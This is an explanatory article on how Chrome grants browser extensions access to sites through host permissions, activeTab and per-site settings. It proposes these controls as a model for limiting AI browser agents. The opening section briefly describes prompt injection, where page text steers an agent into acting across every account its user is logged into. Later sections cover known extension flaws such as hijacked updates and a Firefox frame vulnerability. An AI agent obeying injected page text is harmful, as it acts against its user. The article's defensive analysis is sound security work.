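# Per-site and on-click access for browser extensions, and its use as a model for AI agents

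## How browser extensions get access to web pages

A browser extension is a small program, such as an ad blocker or password manager, that a person adds to a web browser to read or change web pages or to use the browser's own functions. According to Google's *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by Default* (2018), the Chrome Web Store held more than 180,000 extensions in October 2018, and nearly half of Chrome's desktop users actively used them. An extension that can read every page a user opens can read their email and bank statements. Chrome therefore lets people limit an extension to chosen sites, or give it temporary access to a single tab by clicking the extension.

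The same problem has returned with browser agents, which are AI models that read pages and click, type and navigate in a browser for a user. Agents are exposed to prompt injection, which is text in a page or message that a model treats as an instruction even though its user never gave it. If an agent has permanent access to every site, that risk extends to every account where its user is logged in, so browsers' existing controls for extensions are a natural place to look for a remedy.

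### What an extension is made of

Developers write extensions in HTML, CSS and JavaScript, the languages of web pages. Google's *Get started* lists an extension's main parts. The manifest, a file that must be named `manifest.json`, records what the extension is, which permissions it needs and which of its files run where. The service worker is a script that runs in the background and responds to browser events, such as a tab closing. Chrome starts it when an event arrives. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) explains that Chrome stops it after a period of inactivity. The toolbar action is the extension's button beside the address bar, and clicking it runs code or opens a small popup.

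The service worker cannot directly read or change the contents of a web page, so an extension does this through content scripts, which run inside the page. A content script runs in what Google calls an "isolated world", with JavaScript variables separate from the page's, but it shares the page's document object model (DOM), the live structure of text, links and form fields that the browser displays. It can read an open email or rewrite a form, then send what it found to the service worker in a message.

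A simple web clipper, an extension that saves a copy of the current page when its user clicks a button, could have this manifest:

```json
{
  "manifest_version": 3,
  "name": "Page Clipper",
  "version": "1.0",
  "permissions": ["storage", "scripting"],
  "host_permissions": ["<all_urls>"],
  "background": { "service_worker": "worker.js" },
  "action": { "default_title": "Save this page" }
}
```

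The `permissions` line mostly holds API permissions, each a fixed word that gives access to one set of browser functions. For example, `storage` lets the clipper keep data, and `scripting` lets it insert scripts into pages. The `host_permissions` line holds host permissions, which determine the web addresses where the extension may use such functions. Many operations need both kinds. To read a site's cookies, for instance, an extension needs the `cookies` permission and a host permission for that site. Google's list of other uses for host permissions includes inserting content scripts on demand, monitoring network requests and reading the address and title of a tab.

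Host permissions do not control all of an extension's access. An extension with the `tabs` permission can see the addresses of open tabs without any host permission. According to Google's documentation, the `debugger` interface, through which an extension can interact with the browser, does not require one either. A developer can also list sites under a separate `content_scripts` key, and Chrome then runs the named scripts on those sites automatically. *Extension Permissions*, a design document from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, treats that key and host permissions the same way in warnings to users, since either one allows the extension to read and change data on the listed sites.

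### Match patterns and origins

Developers write host permissions as match patterns. A pattern has the form `scheme://host/path`, with asterisks as wildcards:

- `*://mail.google.com/*` covers one host, over both `http` and `https`.
- `https://*.google.com/*` covers secure pages on any google.com host, such as docs.google.com.
- `<all_urls>` covers every address with a permitted scheme, which in practice means the whole web. It extends to files on the user's own computer only if the user separately switches that on.

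A host permission cannot be narrower than a host. Google requires developers to include a path in the pattern, but Chrome ignores it, so a developer who declares `https://example.com/recipes/*` gets all of `https://example.com`. (Chrome does respect the path when it decides where to run the scripts listed under `content_scripts`.)

The reason is probably that browsers separate websites by origin, which is the combination of scheme, host name and port in an address. In *The Web Origin Concept*, the internet standard on the subject, Barth (2011) gives the example that `http://example.com/` and `http://example.com/path/file` share an origin, whereas `https://example.com/` and `http://www.example.com/` each have a different one. Browsers do not isolate pages within one origin. A page that lacks some privilege can usually obtain it through another page of the same origin, so Barth concludes that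 browsers should grant or withhold privileges for an origin as a whole. The boundary doesn't always fall where people would want it. In Barth's example, a university hosts every student's pages under `https://example.edu`, so all the students share one origin.

Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin may generally send information to another origin but may not read information from it. In an example from WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, part of the current HTML standard, a page at bank.example.com gets a security error when it tries to examine the DOM of a page at charity.example.org. CS 161's *Same-Origin Policy*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, describes someone who has a malicious site open alongside Gmail. Without the policy, the site could read that person's mail and send messages under their name.

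Host permissions are an exception to this policy. Each extension has its own origin, and by default requests from that origin to other sites face the same restrictions as requests from a web page. Google's *Cross-origin network requests* explains that once an extension has a host permission for a site, its service worker can fetch data from that site and read the response. Content scripts don't get this exemption because Chrome treats their requests as coming from the page they run in, so a content script that needs data from another site has to get it through the service worker.

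Attackers can exploit that arrangement even when the extension's developer is honest. In Google's example, the content script of a price-lookup extension sends the service worker a web address, and the service worker fetches whatever address it receives. A malicious page may be able to forge such a message and then use the extension to read from any site the extension has access to. Google recommends that the content script send only an item number, from which the service worker builds the address. The attack works because the extension has access to far more than it needs to look up a price.

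### The web clipper's problem

The clipper above shows the same mismatch more clearly. It needs access to only one page at a time, and only when its user clicks the button. But nobody can list in advance the pages a person will want to save, so the developer has declared `<all_urls>`. Google argues in its documentation that without some form of temporary access, a web clipper needs "full, persistent access to every website" in case its user clicks the button. An attacker who takes over the extension gets all of that access too, and can insert a script into the user's bank page even when the user isn't clipping anything.

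Attackers sometimes take over extensions. Seetharam and colleagues describe The Great Suspender, a popular extension whose owner sold it to a new developer, after which an update added malicious code. They also cite a 2024 campaign in which attackers used targeted phishing to get into developers' accounts and push out malicious updates, and the compromise of a Cyberhaven extension for businesses. In each case, the code changed after people had decided to trust the developer and install the extension. Other extensions are malicious from the start. Among 5,551 AI-themed extensions released in the Chrome Web Store between 1 January and 15 September 2025, Seetharam and colleagues found 154 previously undetected malicious ones.

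The clipper has standing access, which lasts until someone removes it, whether or not the extension is using it. The alternative is temporary access, which begins when the user invokes the extension and ends soon afterwards. An attacker who hijacks a clipper with temporary access can still read any page the user clips, but has to wait for a click and then gets one tab for a limited time instead of the whole web indefinitely.

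### Three ways of granting access

Chrome has three routes by which an extension can get access to a site, and the developer chooses among them in the manifest.

| When the user grants access | What the developer declares | How long access lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At installation | `host_permissions` or `content_scripts` | Until someone removes it |
| On request, while the extension is running | `optional_host_permissions` | Until someone removes it |
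| On invoking the extension | `activeTab`, under `permissions` | Until the user moves to another site or closes the tab |

When a user installs an extension, Chrome shows a warning that describes the sites the extension will be able to read and change, and the user accepts by continuing. At that point the user has little to judge by, because they have not yet seen the extension do anything. An extension can request optional permissions later, such as access to a recipe site when the user first tries to save a recipe. The user can refuse without losing the rest of the extension. If the user agrees, the extension still gets ongoing access, and Chrome stores the grant with the browser's other preferences.

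Unlike both, `activeTab` grants access when the user clicks the toolbar button or takes another deliberate action, such as pressing a keyboard shortcut, and Chrome never stores the grant. To convert the clipper, its developer would delete the `host_permissions` line and add `activeTab` to `permissions`. The button would work as before, and Chrome would no longer show a warning about reading data on all websites. This suits a clipper because every use begins with a click. It would not work for an ad blocker, which has to act on each page as it loads.

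### From activeTab to Manifest V3

Chrome added `activeTab` in version 26. Chromium Blog's *Chrome 26 Beta* (2013) announced the beta on 26 February and explained that the permission triggers no installation warning because it has no effect until the user acts. However, developers who found `<all_urls>` more convenient could keep declaring it instead.

On 1 October 2018 Google announced that, from Chrome 70, users could restrict any extension's host access to a list of sites, or require a click before it could access the current page. Google wrote that host permissions had enabled thousands of creative extensions but had also led to "a broad range of misuse", both malicious and unintentional, because they let extensions read and change site data automatically. In *User controls for host permissions*, a guide for developers, Google told them that extensions would keep working as before unless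 a user intervened.

The 2018 announcement also promised a new manifest format, Manifest V3, with easier ways for users to control permissions. According to a December 2020 Chromium Blog post, the Chrome Web Store would start accepting Manifest V3 extensions in mid-January 2021, when Chrome 88 reached its stable release. In Manifest V2, developers listed site addresses and API names together, as in `["cookies", "https://example.com"]`. Manifest V3 moved the addresses to a separate `host_permissions` key.

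The separation was part of a larger plan that was delayed. In *MV3 broad host permissions question*, a thread on Chrome's forum for extension developers, Carothers (2021) described wanting to ask users for access to particular sites as the need arose, without knowing the sites in advance. Manifest V3 had no key for optional hosts. An extension could request only hosts listed in `host_permissions`, and listing every site there already gave it access to all of them. Another developer in the thread complained of "a terrifying warning on installation".

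Simeon Vincent, who worked with extension developers for Chrome, answered on 6 August 2021 that rethinking host permissions was one of the original reasons for Manifest V3. The team wanted users to choose explicitly whether to grant host access, with access on click as the default, and had designed the new key for this. It had planned to release the new default at about the same time as the new format, but the user interface took longer than expected, so developers received the format before Chrome had the permission system it was designed for.

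Chrome 102, which began rolling out on 25 May 2022, added the missing `optional_host_permissions` key (Han, 2022, *Chrome 102*). Google's *What's new in Chrome extensions* describes the key as restoring the ability developers had in Manifest V2 to declare sites that an extension might ask for later.

Manifest V3 made other security changes, notably banning extensions from running code downloaded from a remote server, but broad access remained unsafe. In *Manifest V3 Unveiled*, Pantelaios and Kapravelos (2024) converted 517 known malicious extensions to the new format and ran them. Of these, 154 (30%) still loaded and tried to contact addresses known to be malicious. The number rose to 290 (56%) after the researchers added a manifest entry that let the extensions bring in outside code.

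Google took several more years to retire Manifest V2. According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, Chrome had disabled Manifest V2 extensions by default for all ordinary users by 31 March 2025, although people could still turn them back on. Android Authority reports that Google removed that option in July 2025 and the last workaround in June 2026. According to Chrome Unboxed, Google deleted the remaining Manifest V2 extensions from the Chrome Web Store at the end of August 2026.

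## How activeTab grants temporary access

Once its developer has switched it to `activeTab`, the web clipper cannot read any page until its user invokes it. Google lists four user gestures, meaning deliberate acts that the browser itself can verify, that count as invoking an extension:

- clicking the extension's toolbar action
- choosing an item that the extension has added to the context menu, which opens on a right-click
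- pressing a keyboard shortcut that the extension has registered with Chrome
- accepting a suggestion from the extension in the address bar

Other events don't grant access, even if the user caused them. *In what scenarios does executeScript + activeTab work* (Zhu, 2022) describes replacing `<all_urls>` with `activeTab` in an extension that inserted a script whenever the user switched tabs. Chrome returned an error because switching tabs does not invoke an extension.

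### What the extension receives

Chromium's source file for activeTab (2012), which its developers still revise, shows the order of events. Chrome adds the origin of the page in the current tab to a set of permissions that apply to this extension in this tab. It then sends the new permissions to the processes that run the page and the extension. After that, it runs any code that was waiting for the grant, so the code cannot start before it has permission. Chrome follows the same steps for an extension that asked for permanent access to the site but that the user has set to run only on click.

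With the grant, an extension can:

- insert scripts and style sheets into the page, if its manifest also declares `scripting`
- read the tab's address, title and icon
- capture an image of the tab
- intercept the tab's network requests to the origin of its main frame, which is the page itself as opposed to any pages embedded in it

Screen capture is one case where `activeTab` gives an extension more than `<all_urls>` does. On an ordinary web page, either permission is enough. But Cronin (2018), in *[Extensions] Restrict tabs.captureVisibleTab()*, added rules to Chromium that let an extension capture Chrome's own pages, such as its settings, only with an `activeTab` grant. To capture files on the user's computer, the extension also needs the separate setting that allows file access. Chromium's *Extensions* (2018), a change from the same week, stopped a click from letting extensions read an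 open local file when that setting was off.

The grant also covers more than the page on the screen. Google's documentation describes it as temporary host permission for the tab's origin, and Chromium's code updates the extension's network access to match. So someone who clicks the clipper while reading one webmail message has probably also let it fetch their other messages from that site.

### The Page Redder sample

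Google illustrates the permission with Page Redder, an extension that turns a page red when its user clicks the toolbar button. The manifest declares `activeTab` and `scripting` and lists no sites. Slightly shortened, the service worker is:

```js
function reddenPage() {
  document.body.style.backgroundColor = 'red';
}
chrome.action.onClicked.addListener((tab) => {
  chrome.scripting.executeScript({
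    target: { tabId: tab.id },
    func: reddenPage
  });
});
```

The call to `addListener` registers the code that Chrome runs when someone clicks the button. On a click, Chrome grants access to the tab and then runs that code, passing it a description of the tab. The code calls `executeScript` with the tab's ID and the function `reddenPage`, which Chrome runs inside the page to change the background colour.

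The full Page Redder sample first checks that the tab's address does not contain `chrome://`, the prefix of Chrome's own pages. Even this check relies on the grant, because the extension has no `tabs` permission and could not read the address without the click.

These permissions allow the extension to do more than change a colour. If the developer replaced the line inside `reddenPage` with one that returned `document.body.innerText`, the service worker would receive the text of the page. The manifest and the button the user clicks would stay the same.

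### Why installation shows no warning

Google's reason in 2013 was that `activeTab` has no effect until the user acts. Chromium's design document adds the more general aim of showing as few warnings as possible while keeping them accurate. A warning that an extension can read data on all websites would be misleading for a clipper that can read only one site at a time, after a click.

Firefox also shows no warning for `activeTab`. In a discussion of a security flaw covered below, one Mozilla engineer wrote that hiding the permission from users "seems deceptive", then supposed the reasoning was that users who click an extension's button show that they intend to let it act on the page. By that reasoning, leaving out the warning is reasonable only if the grant covers no more than the user could expect from the click.

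When an extension update asks for more permissions, Chrome disables the extension if they would produce new warnings beyond those for what the user has already granted. `activeTab` produces no warning, so someone who took over an extension with no access to websites could add it in an update without Chrome asking the user to approve it. The new owner would still need users to click the extension's button, but users of a popular extension already do.

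### When access ends

Access lasts as long as the tab stays on the same origin. In Google's example, a user invokes an extension on `https://example.com` and then moves to `https://example.com/foo`, and the extension keeps its access. When the user moves on to `https://chromium.org`, Chrome revokes it. A user who goes back to `https://example.com` has to invoke the extension again.

Chrome changed this rule in version 72. Before then, loading any new page ended the grant.

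| What happens in the tab | Before Chrome 72 | Since Chrome 72 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The page changes its contents without loading a new document | Access continues | Access continues |
| The user reloads the page | Access ends | Access continues |
| The user moves from `https://example.com` to `https://example.com/foo` | Access ends | Access continues |
| The user moves from `https://example.com` to `https://www.example.com` | Access ends | Access ends |
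| The user moves from `https://example.com` to `https://chromium.org` | Access ends | Access ends |
| The user closes the tab | Access ends | Access ends |

Chromium's developers had considered the change for years. *Don't clear the activeTab permission for same-origin navigations* (kalman, August 2014) added code that kept the grant while a tab stayed on one origin. The code took effect only when someone started the browser with an experimental flag that made extensions' scripts wait for a user action, because the developers had not confirmed that the change was safe. A later version of the Chromium source still had the flag, with a comment in which a developer doubted whether the behaviour was good for general use. The current source has neither.

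The new rule began with Chrome 72, according to an older page on Chrome for Developers, Google's documentation site. In Chrome 70, Google had let users restrict any extension to running on click. Under the old rule, those users would have had to click again on every page of a site, which may be why Google changed the rule when it did.

Several documents still describe the old rule. Chromium's design document says access ends when the user "closes or navigates the tab", and Chrome for Developers' *Protect user privacy* says it ends when the user navigates away. Google's current page on `activeTab` contains both versions: it gives the `example.com/foo` example, but further down says access lasts only until the tab "is navigated or is closed". Google probably wrote these sentences before version 72 and never updated them. Chromium's source code confirms the new rule, as it clears the grant only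 when the main page moves to a different origin or the tab closes.

Firefox still has the stricter rule that an extension loses access when the page reloads. When sharmalay reported this in *Cannot inject content script on page refresh with activeTab permission*, Mozilla closed the report as expected behaviour. A later report by maximtop, *Can't execute script having activeTab permission after page reload*, remains open as a request for an improvement, and a commenter there confirmed that Chrome keeps the grant through reloads.

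Chrome's newer rule probably doesn't let an extension reach much more data, because a script on one page can usually fetch the other pages of its origin. The larger difference is that access lasts longer. Under the old rule, an extension lost access at the next page load, but now it can also watch what the user types on later pages of the site.

Chromium's code sets no time limit on activeTab access. Many people leave a webmail tab open all day, and a single click on a clipper extension in that tab gives the extension access for as long as the tab stays on that site. But a task that crosses several sites, as an AI agent's often does, would need a new click on each one.

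Browsers have also failed to end access when they should. In *activeTab extension has access to page after turning the extension off*, Hatcher (2024) found that in WebKit, the engine behind Safari, an extension kept its temporary access after the user turned the extension off and on again. WebKit's developers fixed this the same day.

### Granting access by using the tool

Most permission systems ask the user a separate question, either at installation or in a later dialog box. With `activeTab`, the user grants access by using the extension. Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012) developed this principle for operating systems in general in *User-Driven Access Control*, around the time Chromium's developers were first writing `activeTab`. They objected that install-time manifests make people decide out of context and then give applications permanent access. They also objected to prompts, which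 people learn to ignore because a question about whether to allow the camera seems pointless to someone who has just pressed a camera button.

Their alternative was a button that belongs to the system instead of the application. An application that needs a photo leaves space on its screen for the system's camera button. When the user presses the button, the system takes a photo and passes it to the application. The application can't press or cover the button. The system activates the button only after it has been fully visible for at least 200 milliseconds, so an application can't capture a click by making the button appear just as the user is about to click something else.

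Roesner and colleagues tested how much this would restrict real software by examining 100 popular Android applications. They observed 143 uses of resources such as the camera, location and contacts, and 62% of these needed only one-time or session access in direct response to a user's action. Only five of the applications needed permanent access. They also surveyed 186 people about when applications could use such resources. On average, most respondents believed that an application could not use a resource before they pressed the relevant button, and most thought it should not be able to. The applications were phone software from 2011 and the respondents were mostly men, so neither result shows how many browser extensions could work without standing access. The results do suggest that tying access to a click fits what people already expect.

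A later study, *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, reached a compatible conclusion. It suggested that applications might not need separate dialogs for resources they mostly use interactively, but that background use should have its own authorization.

The principle has roots in capability security. In a capability system, a program can use a resource only if it holds a reference to it, and that reference grants the permission. Roesner and colleagues trace their approach to Yee's work on aligning usability with security in such systems, and to two experimental desktops, CapDesk and Polaris. Programs on these desktops started with minimal privileges and received individual files through a "powerbox", a file-selection window controlled by the system. When a user picked a file there, the program received both the file selection and permission to open it. By 2012, Mac OS X Lion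 and Windows 8 had adopted the approach for choosing files. Clicking the clipper similarly identifies a tab and authorizes access to it.

However, `activeTab` is looser than the system that Roesner and colleagues built. In their design, an application with one-time camera access receives a single photo and never controls the camera. The equivalent for a clipper would be a single copy of the page. Chrome instead gives the extension direct use of the tab, which is closer to what Roesner and colleagues call session access, and the extension can keep using the tab after it has clipped the page.

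A click on an extension's button is also weaker evidence of what the user wants than a click on a camera button. The extension's developer chooses the icon and label, and any click on the button grants access, even if the user only wants to open the extension's settings. Roesner and colleagues made this criticism of Flash, a browser plugin that required a click or keystroke before certain operations, noting that people often click for reasons unrelated to the access they are granting.

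One of their experiments suggests that an accurate indicator elsewhere on the screen would not help much. The application controlled how its copy and paste buttons looked, while the system showed each button's true function in text beside the cursor. Most participants didn't notice the text, and misleading buttons succeeded in 87% of the attack trials.

### Frames from other origins

Web pages often contain frames, regions that display another page, such as an advertisement or a payment form. Chrome's grant covers only the main page's origin, so an extension with `activeTab` alone cannot insert scripts into a frame from a different origin. A screenshot presumably still includes what the frame displays.

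Firefox once lacked this restriction. Zilberman, in *An extension can XSS any domain with only the ActiveTab permission*, built an extension that requested only `activeTab`. When the user clicked its button, the extension added an invisible frame to the current page, loaded a different site of the attacker's choice in it, and ran a script there that read the site's cookies. One click on a harmless page could therefore expose the user's account on any site where they were logged in, provided the browser would load some address on that site in a frame.

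At first a Mozilla engineer replied that the behaviour was intentional, and that any site worth attacking should forbid other sites from displaying it in a frame. Zilberman answered that sites usually apply that protection only to their main pages. An attacker could load a minor file in a frame, such as the site's logo, and a script in that frame would still run with the site's origin. Another engineer concluded that the flaw made `activeTab` effectively as dangerous as `<all_urls>`, except that the user had to click first.

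Mozilla rated the flaw as moderate, partly because it required a click, and fixed it in Firefox 58. Ubuntu's *CVE-2018-5116* (2018), a public record of the vulnerability, gives it a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The higher rating seems more accurate for an extension whose button people press every day.

Mozilla's engineers had planned the fix so that extensions could still reach frames in the page's original HTML. Firefox 105 narrowed access for Manifest V3 extensions to frames that share the main page's origin, as Chrome and Safari already did (zombie, *Make activeTab target sameOriginWithTop iframes in MV3*). A Mozilla developer later explained that users can generally see which tab an extension is acting on but cannot easily know where the tab's frames come from (*activeTab does not enable scripting.executeScript to execute in iframe with different origin*, a thread begun by vasvir2).

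That restriction leads some honest developers back to broad access. The extension in that thread had to scan frames from another origin, and its available alternative was to request `<all_urls>`, which the Mozilla developer called "far more dangerous/scary". The Mozilla developer favoured a new permission, perhaps named `activeTabAndFrames`, that would cover everything on the current page. Developers of Chrome extensions face the same choice. Gordon (2024), in *inject Script In Cross-Domain iFrame on Action Button Click*, asked how to paste text into a frame from another domain. Another developer replied that `activeTab` intentionally excludes such frames and that the only solution was to request optional permissions.

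### What revocation cannot undo

Having to wait for a click holds back an attacker who has taken over an extension. But the wait may be short if the user clicks the extension many times a day, and the attacker can encourage clicks. Roesner and colleagues describe a malicious tic-tac-toe game whose squares are really buttons that grant access to the player's location. An extension could similarly put a daily coupon or a game behind its toolbar button.

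After the click, a script can read the entire main page, including text not visible on the screen, and send it to an attacker's server before the user has finished reading the first paragraph. Roesner and colleagues excluded this problem from their threat model, noting that an application that already has a user's data can leak it over the network. They suggested that techniques for tracking information flow might help, but their own design controls only when an application gets access.

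When the tab moves to another origin, Chromium's code revokes the extension's access by deleting its permissions for the tab, updating its network access and notifying the processes that run web pages. This does not delete data the extension has already saved, and it cannot delete copies on someone else's server.

That code also doesn't remove scripts the extension has already inserted. This usually doesn't matter, because a script stops when the browser discards its page. But many web applications, including webmail services, can change screens without loading a new document, so an inserted script can keep running. Chromium can also take temporary access away from a single extension while the page stays open. The function that does this clears the same permissions and has no step for stopping scripts, so a script already in the page presumably runs until the user reloads or leaves the page.

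A script can also act on the page with the user's login, for instance by filling in and submitting a form. If it adds a forwarding address on a webmail page, the mail service will keep forwarding messages after Chrome revokes the extension's access, until someone notices the address and removes it.

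## How Chrome withholds access site by site

The developer decides whether an extension uses `activeTab`, but since Chrome 70 users have been able to impose a similar limit themselves. Someone who installs the original web clipper, which has `<all_urls>` in its manifest, can change the extension's site access setting. Chrome then withholds access to any site the setting doesn't cover, even though the manifest requires it.

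### The three settings

Users can change the setting from the extension's right-click menu or from Chrome's page for managing extensions, `chrome://extensions`. There are three choices.

| Setting | On a site the user has chosen | On another site the extension requested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On click | Access after a click (this setting has no list of sites) | Access after a click |
| On specific sites | Automatic access | Access after a click |
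| On all sites | Automatic access | Automatic access |

A click gives the extension the same temporary access to the tab that `activeTab` would. "On specific sites" therefore doesn't block an extension on unlisted sites. If the clipper's user lists only a recipe site, the clipper can read that site at any time, and it can still read the user's webmail if the user clicks the button there. None of the settings gives an extension access to sites that its manifest doesn't request or to Chrome's restricted pages, such as `chrome://settings`.

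Users have fewer choices for some extensions. Chromium's permissions manager (2021), the source code that determines each extension's access, enables the "on all sites" option only for an extension that requested access to every site or to a set of sites nearly as broad. An extension that declares `activeTab` and no sites can run only on click.

Chrome's site access settings can withhold an extension's host permissions but never its API permissions, so `tabs` and presumably `debugger` still work on sites where the user has withheld access. Google's *Install and manage extensions*, a help page for users, warns that the settings don't affect extensions that change network access through a VPN or proxy. People also can't change the settings for extensions their employer installed.

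### How Chrome computes an extension's access

Chrome combines several sets of permissions, which Chromium's design document defines:

- Required permissions are those the manifest demands, including the sites listed under `content_scripts`.
- Optional permissions are those the manifest lists for the extension to request later.
- Granted permissions are all those the user has ever approved and not revoked, whether at installation, in an update or in answer to a request.
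- Active permissions are those the extension has switched on at the moment. An extension can give up an optional permission, which removes it from the active set but not from the granted set.
- Runtime-granted permissions are those the user has allowed since installation, either through the site settings or by agreeing to an optional request.
- Withheld permissions are required host permissions that the user has not let the extension use.

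When a user has restricted an extension, Chrome calculates the host permissions it can currently use as follows:

```
current = active ∩ (required ∪ optional) ∩ runtime-granted
```

The symbol ∪ combines two sets, and ∩ keeps only what they have in common. An extension can therefore use a site only if the manifest includes it, the extension has switched it on and the user has allowed it. Under the "on all sites" setting, Chrome skips the last condition.

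Suppose the clipper's user chooses "on specific sites" and adds `https://recipes.example`. The required and active sets both contain `<all_urls>`, the optional set is empty, and the runtime-granted set contains only the recipe site. Only that site is in all three terms, so the clipper can access it automatically. Chrome subtracts the current set from the required set to get the withheld permissions, which here cover the rest of the web. This calculation doesn't include temporary access from a click.

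Granted permissions don't appear in the formula either. Chrome uses them to decide whether an update needs the user's approval. Suppose version 1 of an extension requires access to browsing history, version 2 drops it and version 3 requires it again. For people who first installed version 2, Chrome disables version 3 until they approve it. Those who installed version 1 have already granted the permission, so Chrome restores it without a prompt. A new owner who bought the extension from its developer after version 2 could regain its old access this way.

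Withholding gives more protection against such updates. A new version may add sites to the required set, but Chrome still keeps only those that are also in the runtime-granted set. If the user has limited the clipper to one recipe site, an update can't add their bank's site to the runtime-granted set.

### The Google Maps example

Sometimes the user's grant and the extension's request overlap without either containing the other. In Chromium's example, an extension requests `*://google.com/maps`, which covers the Maps page over both `http` and `https`. The user grants `https://*.google.com/*`, which covers every page on google.com and its subdomains, but only over `https`.

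Chrome gives the extension only the overlap between what it requested and what the user granted, which here is `https://google.com/maps`. This excludes the unencrypted `http` address, which the user never approved, and Gmail, which the extension never requested.

| Address | In the extension's request? | In the user's grant? | Can the extension use it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `https://google.com/maps` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
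| `http://google.com/maps` | Yes | No | No |
| `https://mail.google.com/` | No | Yes | No |
| `https://google.com/search` | No | Yes | No |

The resulting pattern is not written in the manifest or the user's list, so a developer who searches either one for it will find only broader patterns that cover it.

The last row of the table is true only for sites listed under `content_scripts`, because Chrome ignores the path in a host permission. An extension that lists `*://google.com/maps` as a host permission has in effect requested all of google.com, so the overlap with the user's grant is `https://google.com/*`, which includes the search page.

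The stored grant in this example is much broader than the request. Chromium's developers allowed this deliberately so that people could allow a site with a simple control, without working out the exact pattern the extension needs, and so that a later request for another part of the same site would succeed automatically. For security, however, they didn't want the running extension to hold permissions it didn't need. Chrome therefore stores the broad grant in the user's preferences and gives the extension only the part that overlaps with its request.

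The drawback of the second convenience is that a user who allowed `https://*.google.com/*` for the sake of Maps has also allowed Gmail in advance. If an update adds Gmail to the manifest, the extension will get access to it without a new choice in the site settings. Chrome would still disable the extension if the update produced a new permission warning, but a user who accepted that warning would get no second chance to withhold Gmail.

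### Sites where the user allows or blocks every extension

The design document's formula is no longer complete. The current Chromium source also keeps two lists that apply to all extensions at once: sites where the user allows every extension and sites where the user blocks every extension. The first list adds a term:

```
current = active ∩ (required ∪ optional)
          ∩ (runtime-granted ∪ allowed for all extensions)
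```

Chrome denies access to any site on the second list, even if the formula would allow it. A site can't be on both lists, so adding it to one removes it from the other.

In one of Chromium's tests for the two lists (2022), an extension requests `allowed.example` and `restricted.example`, and the test withholds both. The test then adds `allowed.example` and `unrequested.example` to the list of sites where every extension may run. The extension gains access to `allowed.example` but not to `unrequested.example`, because its manifest doesn't include that site. When the test takes `allowed.example` off the list, the extension loses access to it.

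Other tests give an extension access to `<all_urls>` and then block a site for all extensions. When the extension tries to insert a script there, Chrome returns the error "Blocked". A request from its service worker to the site also fails, and a content script that should run automatically does not.

Both lists store origins, so neither can distinguish between parts of a site. According to a comment in Chromium's code, a user could not block an extension on google.com/maps while allowing it on google.com/search. Extensions installed by an employer or built into the browser can bypass both lists.

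Most people probably can't use either list yet, because both depend on a new extensions menu that Google began testing with a small percentage of people on Canary, Chrome's most experimental version. Google's *Prepare your extension as we begin testing a new extensions menu* (2024) describes a control that blocks all extensions on a site, but not one that allows them all. Chromium's list of experimental features (2017), which its developers still update, puts the control that allows all extensions behind a separate switch. Google's release notes for extension developers, which cover versions up to Chrome 153, describe the menu as experimental and announce no general release. Without the menu, both lists are empty and the original formula still holds.

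### What stops working when access is withheld

Many developers assume their extension can always access the sites listed in its manifest. If Chrome withholds access to a site, the result depends on which function the extension uses.

When Chrome withholds an extension's access to a site, it doesn't run the extension's content scripts there until the user grants access. Suppose a dictionary extension normally adds definitions to every page, and its user sets it to run on click. When a page loads, Chrome holds the script in a queue for that tab and puts a badge on the extension's icon to show that the extension is requesting access. If the user clicks the icon, Chrome grants access to the tab and runs the script. If the user moves to another page first, Chrome discards the queue.

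In Chromium's code for waiting scripts (2014), that click runs either the waiting scripts or the button's normal action, but not both. Someone who clicks to look up a word in the dictionary's popup may therefore see definitions appear in the page instead, and have to click again to open the popup.

The same code makes an exception for an extension whose button opens a side panel, a pane beside the page. Unless the extension already has something waiting to run, clicking the button opens or closes the panel without granting access to the tab. Chromium's developers reasoned that a panel can stay open while the user switches tabs, so access to one tab should not carry over to the next.

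A click comes too late for some extensions because they have to act before the page finishes loading. This applies to scripts that run at the start of loading, marked `document_start`, and to extensions that intercept network requests with the `webRequest` functions. *Show a "refresh" bubble when needed with click-to-script* (Devlin, 2016) added a prompt that asks the user to reload the page after clicking, and Chrome doesn't run the waiting actions until the user does. The prompt works because access now continues after a reload.

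Google's developer guide also lists `document_end` scripts, which run once the browser has built the page's DOM, as needing a reload. Chromium's source code requires a reload only for `document_start` scripts and request interception, so a `document_end` script runs as soon as the user clicks. The guide dates from the introduction of the settings and may be out of date on this point.

Chrome shows the same reload prompt when a user takes access away by switching an extension to "on click". Chromium's code for changing site settings (2022) clears the extension's temporary access to the tab, but its developers note that it is hard to tell whether the extension has already affected the page. Reloading removes any script the extension had inserted, but the user decides whether to accept the prompt.

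Blocked cookie reads and background requests are harder for users to diagnose. When a service worker reads a site's cookies or fetches data from the site, there may be no tab open on that site, so Chrome has nowhere to show the access request. The call fails with the same error as if the manifest had never listed the site. The extension's code can detect the error, but the user sees no badge. For example, a price tracker that checks shops in the background could stop finding new prices if its user has set it to run on click, and Chrome wouldn't show the user why.

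Google advises developers to use optional permissions in such cases. A developer can also call `permissions.contains()` to check whether the extension has access to a site before using it, and explain the problem in the extension's interface if it doesn't.

Chrome can also withhold access in an embedded frame without showing a badge. Devlin (2016), in *Don't show a blocked action for webRequest on subframes*, changed Chromium so that blocked requests in frames no longer triggered a badge. Chrome could not grant access to a frame's origin at the time, so clicking the badge would not have helped.

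### Turning off one extension on one site

None of the three settings lets an extension run on all sites except one. Tassinari (2025) asked Chrome's developers for this option in August 2025, in *"extensions-menu-access-control" allow to disable one extension on one website*. The writing assistant Grammarly was altering the DOM of a website Tassinari was developing, but blocking all extensions there would also have disabled React's developer tools, which Tassinari needed.

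The other controls would not have helped much. With "on specific sites", Tassinari would have had to list every other site where Grammarly should run. With "on click", Grammarly would have stayed off the development site, but Tassinari would have had to click to run it everywhere else.

Oliver Dunk, who works with extension developers for Chrome, replied that the team had considered the idea but had no plans to add it. They had concluded that it "added too many additional states to the access extensions have". Dunk said the team was trying to balance control with simplicity, because many users already struggle to understand when extensions can run.

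Tassinari then listed several reasons to want finer control. Existing or experimental controls cover two of them. One is keeping untrusted extensions away from a bank's site, for which Tassinari agreed that blocking all extensions was a good option. The other is running an extension on only a few sites. The controls don't cover turning off extensions that are unnecessary on a particular site or that break it. Tassinari later gave another example of breakage, saying that the ad blocker uBlock Origin and the note-taking site Notion kept crashing when used together.

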